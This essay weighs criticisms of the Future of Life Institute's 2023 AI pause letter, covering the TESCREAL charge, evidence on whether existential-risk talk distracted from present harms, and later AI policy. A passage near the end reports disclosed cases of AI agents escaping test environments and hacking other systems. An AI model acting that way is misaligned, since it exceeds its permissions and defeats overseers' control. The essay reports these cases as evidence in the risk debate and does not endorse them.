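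Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted to stop and consider the risks of deploying generative AI so quickly. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) reported that his organisation was about to ask the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin told the magazine that he had signed the letter even though he was not personally concerned about existential dangers.

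Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked FLI to remove his name a day after signing. Of the signatories, he came closest to feeling that he had endorsed the wrong thing. But Wired links his withdrawal to a debate among scientists about what to demand, and he still thought the industry was moving too fast.

### Whether the signatories' motives clear FLI

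The critics can fairly reply that none of this answers a charge against the people who wrote the letter. Marcus says FLI had finished the text, and about 30 significant people had signed it, before he saw it. Struckman and Kupiec themselves think the letter became famous because expert signatures made it credible. FLI could have used Vardi's and Rotenberg's worries to make its own, quite different worries more credible.

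The signatories' accounts make it harder to believe that FLI hid its purpose. Marcus wrote of "the long term risk movement that the FLI itself is associated with" and signed anyway. Bengio also signed, though he disagreed with much of that movement's writing. Both knew what FLI was and decided that the request was worth supporting.

FLI was also fairly open about what it wanted people to believe. In 2022, its website already described existential risk from AI and attributed it to the competence of AI systems rather than to malevolence. In a podcast interview in April 2023, Tegmark blamed the race between laboratories on "Moloch", a figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* who has come to stand for competitive pressure that drives everyone towards a result nobody chose. FLI seems to have wanted readers to take existential risk from AI seriously and to see the race as its cause. Anyone who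 calls that belief "longtermism" can say that the letter promoted it, but the letter did so openly, which makes it advocacy rather than propaganda. There is much less evidence that FLI used the letter to spread the philosophical view about future generations.

### One label for people who disagree about a pause

The TESCREAL label might still connect the letter to a larger ideology even if the text never states that ideology. Brennan agrees that the concept has some use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree sharply about a pause, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will become very strange very soon, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like liberal democrats to a medieval peasant.

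Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these ideas as if they accepted all of them. An effective altruist may find the arguments about AI risk convincing but have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. If so, both Torres and Yudkowsky want a longer halt than FLI asked for, although only Yudkowsky is supposed to hold these ideas.

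Torres answers that the two camps ultimately want the same thing. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres grants that accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, differ in important ways from effective altruists, but argues that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical" and that they would be about an inch apart on a five-foot-wide map of ideologies. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, also uses the term TESCREAL critically and applies it to both "AI doomers" and accelerationists, but he regards both groups as sincere.

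This answer works reasonably well for Yudkowsky and Andreessen. It is less convincing for the letter, because people with very different hopes for the distant future could agree on what FLI wanted for the next six months. The best support for Torres in the text is FLI's promise that humanity "can enjoy a flourishing future with AI", which shows that FLI wanted to delay more powerful systems rather than give them up. But the future FLI describes, in which we enjoy the benefits of existing AI systems and society has time to adapt, is much more modest than a cosmic utopia.

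FLI went further in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories soon afterwards. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* lists Bengio and Hinton among the signatories, along with the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the actor Stephen Fry, and Wozniak, who had also signed in 2023. It would be hard to call this group longtermist except on a very loose definition.

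As with the pause letter, the variety of signatories doesn't show what FLI itself wanted. The ban could end one day, which leaves the posthuman future Torres describes possible, so Torres could read it as another postponement. But FLI also made ending the ban depend on public support, so ordinary people could refuse that future altogether.

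## Whether the letter drew attention away from present harms

The claim that the letter distracted from present harms is a causal one. Journalists, lawmakers and funders have limited time and money, so if existential risk takes up more of both, present harms may get less. The pause letter is at fault only if this happened and the letter contributed to it.

The letter's effect is hard to isolate. GPT-4 was already in the news when the letter appeared. Within ten weeks, Yudkowsky had argued in Time magazine for shutting AI development down, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about the technology, and the Center for AI Safety had published a statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nearly all the evidence is therefore about talk of existential risk in general, and FLI deserves only part of any credit or blame.

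### How talk of extinction could crowd out other harms

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the critics' reasoning from press articles and interviews. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at FLI, so the paper is partly a reply by an interested party. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
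- technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for regulating themselves;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- politicians write laws about future AI systems.

The remaining premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the worry. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. They also point out that Google's chief executive took an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed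 one about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

The point about investment is convincing. The Google example is weak, because a company can fix an embarrassing product and still talk to lawmakers mainly about the distant future. Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender gave an example of this in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in early 2024. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments. Hanna and Bender called the commitments "toothless" and thought they hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of real ones.

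But the pause letter fits this part of the argument badly. FLI asked for audits, liability and a moratorium that governments would impose if necessary, which is close to the opposite of self-regulation.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the idea that attention is always zero-sum. Interest in AI can grow, as it did in 2023, so that every kind of AI risk gets more attention than before. But they concede that "some" distraction is possible. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce the main risk. A regulator with a small staff might have to choose between these priorities. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for institutions with fixed budgets and agendas than for the public conversation as a whole.

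### FLI's reply and its later work

On 31 March 2023, the day Gebru, Bender and their co-authors published their statement, the Future of Life Institute addressed whether it cared about present harms. It called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to labour, weapons and environmental damage "deeply concerning", and said that these and the risks of more powerful AI were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It said it had supported the EU's AI Act, action by the US Federal Trade Commission on misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons. It also said that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the pause letter to urge governments to move faster on its AI ethics principles. If so, the letter helped at least one programme that deals with present harms.

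The reply is true but doesn't settle much, because an organisation can care about two problems and spend nearly all its money on one. FLI's later actions are a better test.

The Future of Life Institute has kept working on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Its *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) describes a likely treaty that would ban weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and would regulate the rest. This counts as work on a present harm, since the International Committee of the Red Cross calls such weapons "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*.

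Computer Weekly quoted Aguirre calling the main UN forum on these weapons "a dead end", because it works by consensus, so a few countries can block any agreement. In September 2026, FLI nevertheless co-sponsored a meeting in New York at which ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin at that forum in November. The Science Diplomat reported that governments there agreed to start drafting rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

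FLI has also taken up AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. In *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life*, Hardin (2026) announced that FLI would help Florida train crisis counsellors to recognise psychological harm from chatbots and create a form for notifying the state of harm. The same month, FLI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several parents' and religious groups. One of its principles is that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI.

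A sceptic could say that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is using these issues to win support for its older cause. FLI still describes its work as reducing extreme risks. Some campaigners openly recommend this strategy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who want to reduce AI risk, including the risk of extinction, should talk to the public about jobs and children, because these topics are more likely to create demand for regulation. Two of the paper's authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which also endorsed the declaration.

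It is unclear whether FLI reasons this way. If it does, its motives are mixed, but it has a reason to draw attention to present harms. The better objection is that FLI's work on weapons and companions does little for people misjudged by biased systems or for badly paid data workers, who were among the critics' main concerns in 2023.

### What people think after reading about extinction

The best direct test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

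Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

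The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both Study 1 and Study 3. In Study 1, ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In Study 3 the rise was smaller and not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses. People in every group in Study 3 also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

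In Study 2, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale (β = −0.42, adjusted P = 0.051). The adjusted P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it would be wrong to conclude that there was no effect. But Study 3 found a slight rise instead (β = 0.11, adjusted P = 0.67).

Study 3 deserves more weight because it had 4,800 participants, compared with 3,000 in Study 2, and each rated more statements. But all of Study 3's participants were American, while half of Study 2's were British, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

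The experiments are also limited because people rated each risk separately and could give every risk the highest score. A newspaper's front page and a parliamentary timetable have limited space, so attention to one risk can leave less for another.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The study measured which messages might move people to sign a petition or contact a politician, not whether one message makes people forget another. Still, it seems unlikely that the least compelling theme could have made the public forget about jobs.

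They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter and similar statements. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The letter seems to have had little lasting effect on public attention, which limits both the good and the harm it could have done.

Neither study tells us much about institutions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues conclude in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that the claim about distraction "remains contested". They think Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the claim about individuals, but don't settle what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

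### Summits, grants and laws

The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI were part of a "visibility gap" between speculative risks and real consequences. Most of its authors work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

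A review of 167 papers found a large literature on present harms, especially bias. Any gap is therefore between what researchers study and what governments discuss. The summit's organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, but its agenda had limited room, and existential risk took up most of it.

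Other governments' decisions that year fit the claim less well. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Trump later rescinded it for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an early analysis by Grunewald, published on the EA Forum in 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and disclosed being closer to people concerned with existential risk than to those who focus on present harms. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after that spring's burst of coverage of extinction risk than before it. Bender and Narayanan, both critics of the letter, gained Twitter followers faster during or after the burst.

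Grunewald also used a simple statistical model to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches on other subjects. The model showed no clear effect for most subjects. Interest in copyright fell somewhat, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose. The model assumes that only general interest in AI influenced both kinds of search. This is unlikely, and Grunewald accepts that the evidence is weak.

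Funders continued to back the letter's critics and their concerns in the months after it appeared. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but set no deadline. These decisions came too soon after the letter to show whether priorities shifted gradually.

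*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 12,385 articles on AI's negative effects, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 37 per cent of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harm and 31 per cent covered deliberate misuse. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20 per cent, as did the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This last category includes ordinary malfunctions as well as loss of control, so existential risk must have had a smaller share. The figures combine the months before and after the letter, so they cannot show whether the share changed. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an OECD paper that found growing coverage of synthetic media, child safety, fraud and disruption to jobs.

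Lawmakers have also become more active on at least one present harm. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*. In California, operators must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human, according to a California Assembly analysis. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. Ambrose thinks many of the bills are misguided and warns against "moral panic".

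Critics can reply that present harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction, and that protecting children from chatbots does nothing about racist algorithms. Both replies are fair, though the first is almost impossible to test. But anyone who claims that the letter reduced attention to present harms should be able to show where that attention fell, and apart from the Bletchley agenda there is little evidence that it did.

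The claim still has academic defenders. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) follows Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff in calling existential risk an "ideological distraction" from the power of a few technology companies. He says this distraction diverts funding and policy attention, helps dominant firms avoid antitrust and privacy rules, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. But he offers no figures for funding or legislation over time, and most of his evidence is about whether superintelligence is likely at all, which is a separate question.

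### Whether the risk was imaginary

Calling the letter a distraction from present harms implies that the risks it warned about deserve less attention than they get. Whether that is true depends on whether those risks are real.

Hanna and Bender stated this premise clearly, describing extinction as an "imagined potential". They wrote that language models have no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. They also made an objection that was good in early 2024: nobody could check OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 solved problems absent from its training data, because OpenAI would not disclose the data.

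It no longer supports the conclusion. AI systems now match or beat experts at many intellectual tasks, including previously unpublished problems. One can still deny that these systems understand what they are doing, but that is now a dispute about what "understand" means. FLI's 2023 claim that AI was becoming human-competitive at general tasks was contestable at the time but has turned out to be right.

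AI systems' skill at intellectual tasks doesn't show whether people will lose control of them. El Louadi argued in November 2025 that no AI system had improved itself in a sustained way without people directing the work.

But AI systems can escape control in smaller ways without improving themselves. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. These incidents fall far short of the loss of control of civilisation that FLI warned of, but they make it harder to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

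The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Tallinn, argues that critics need more than doubt to set the risk aside. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. For a threat to the whole species, he suggests a very rough ceiling of about one in ten million, the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation.

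Price acknowledges that his principle could justify endless worry about absurdly unlikely disasters, but he replies that leading AI researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny. He also thinks governments should deal with immediate and existential risks together. His principle is a good reason to take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't determine how much of a limited budget a regulator should take from work on discrimination.
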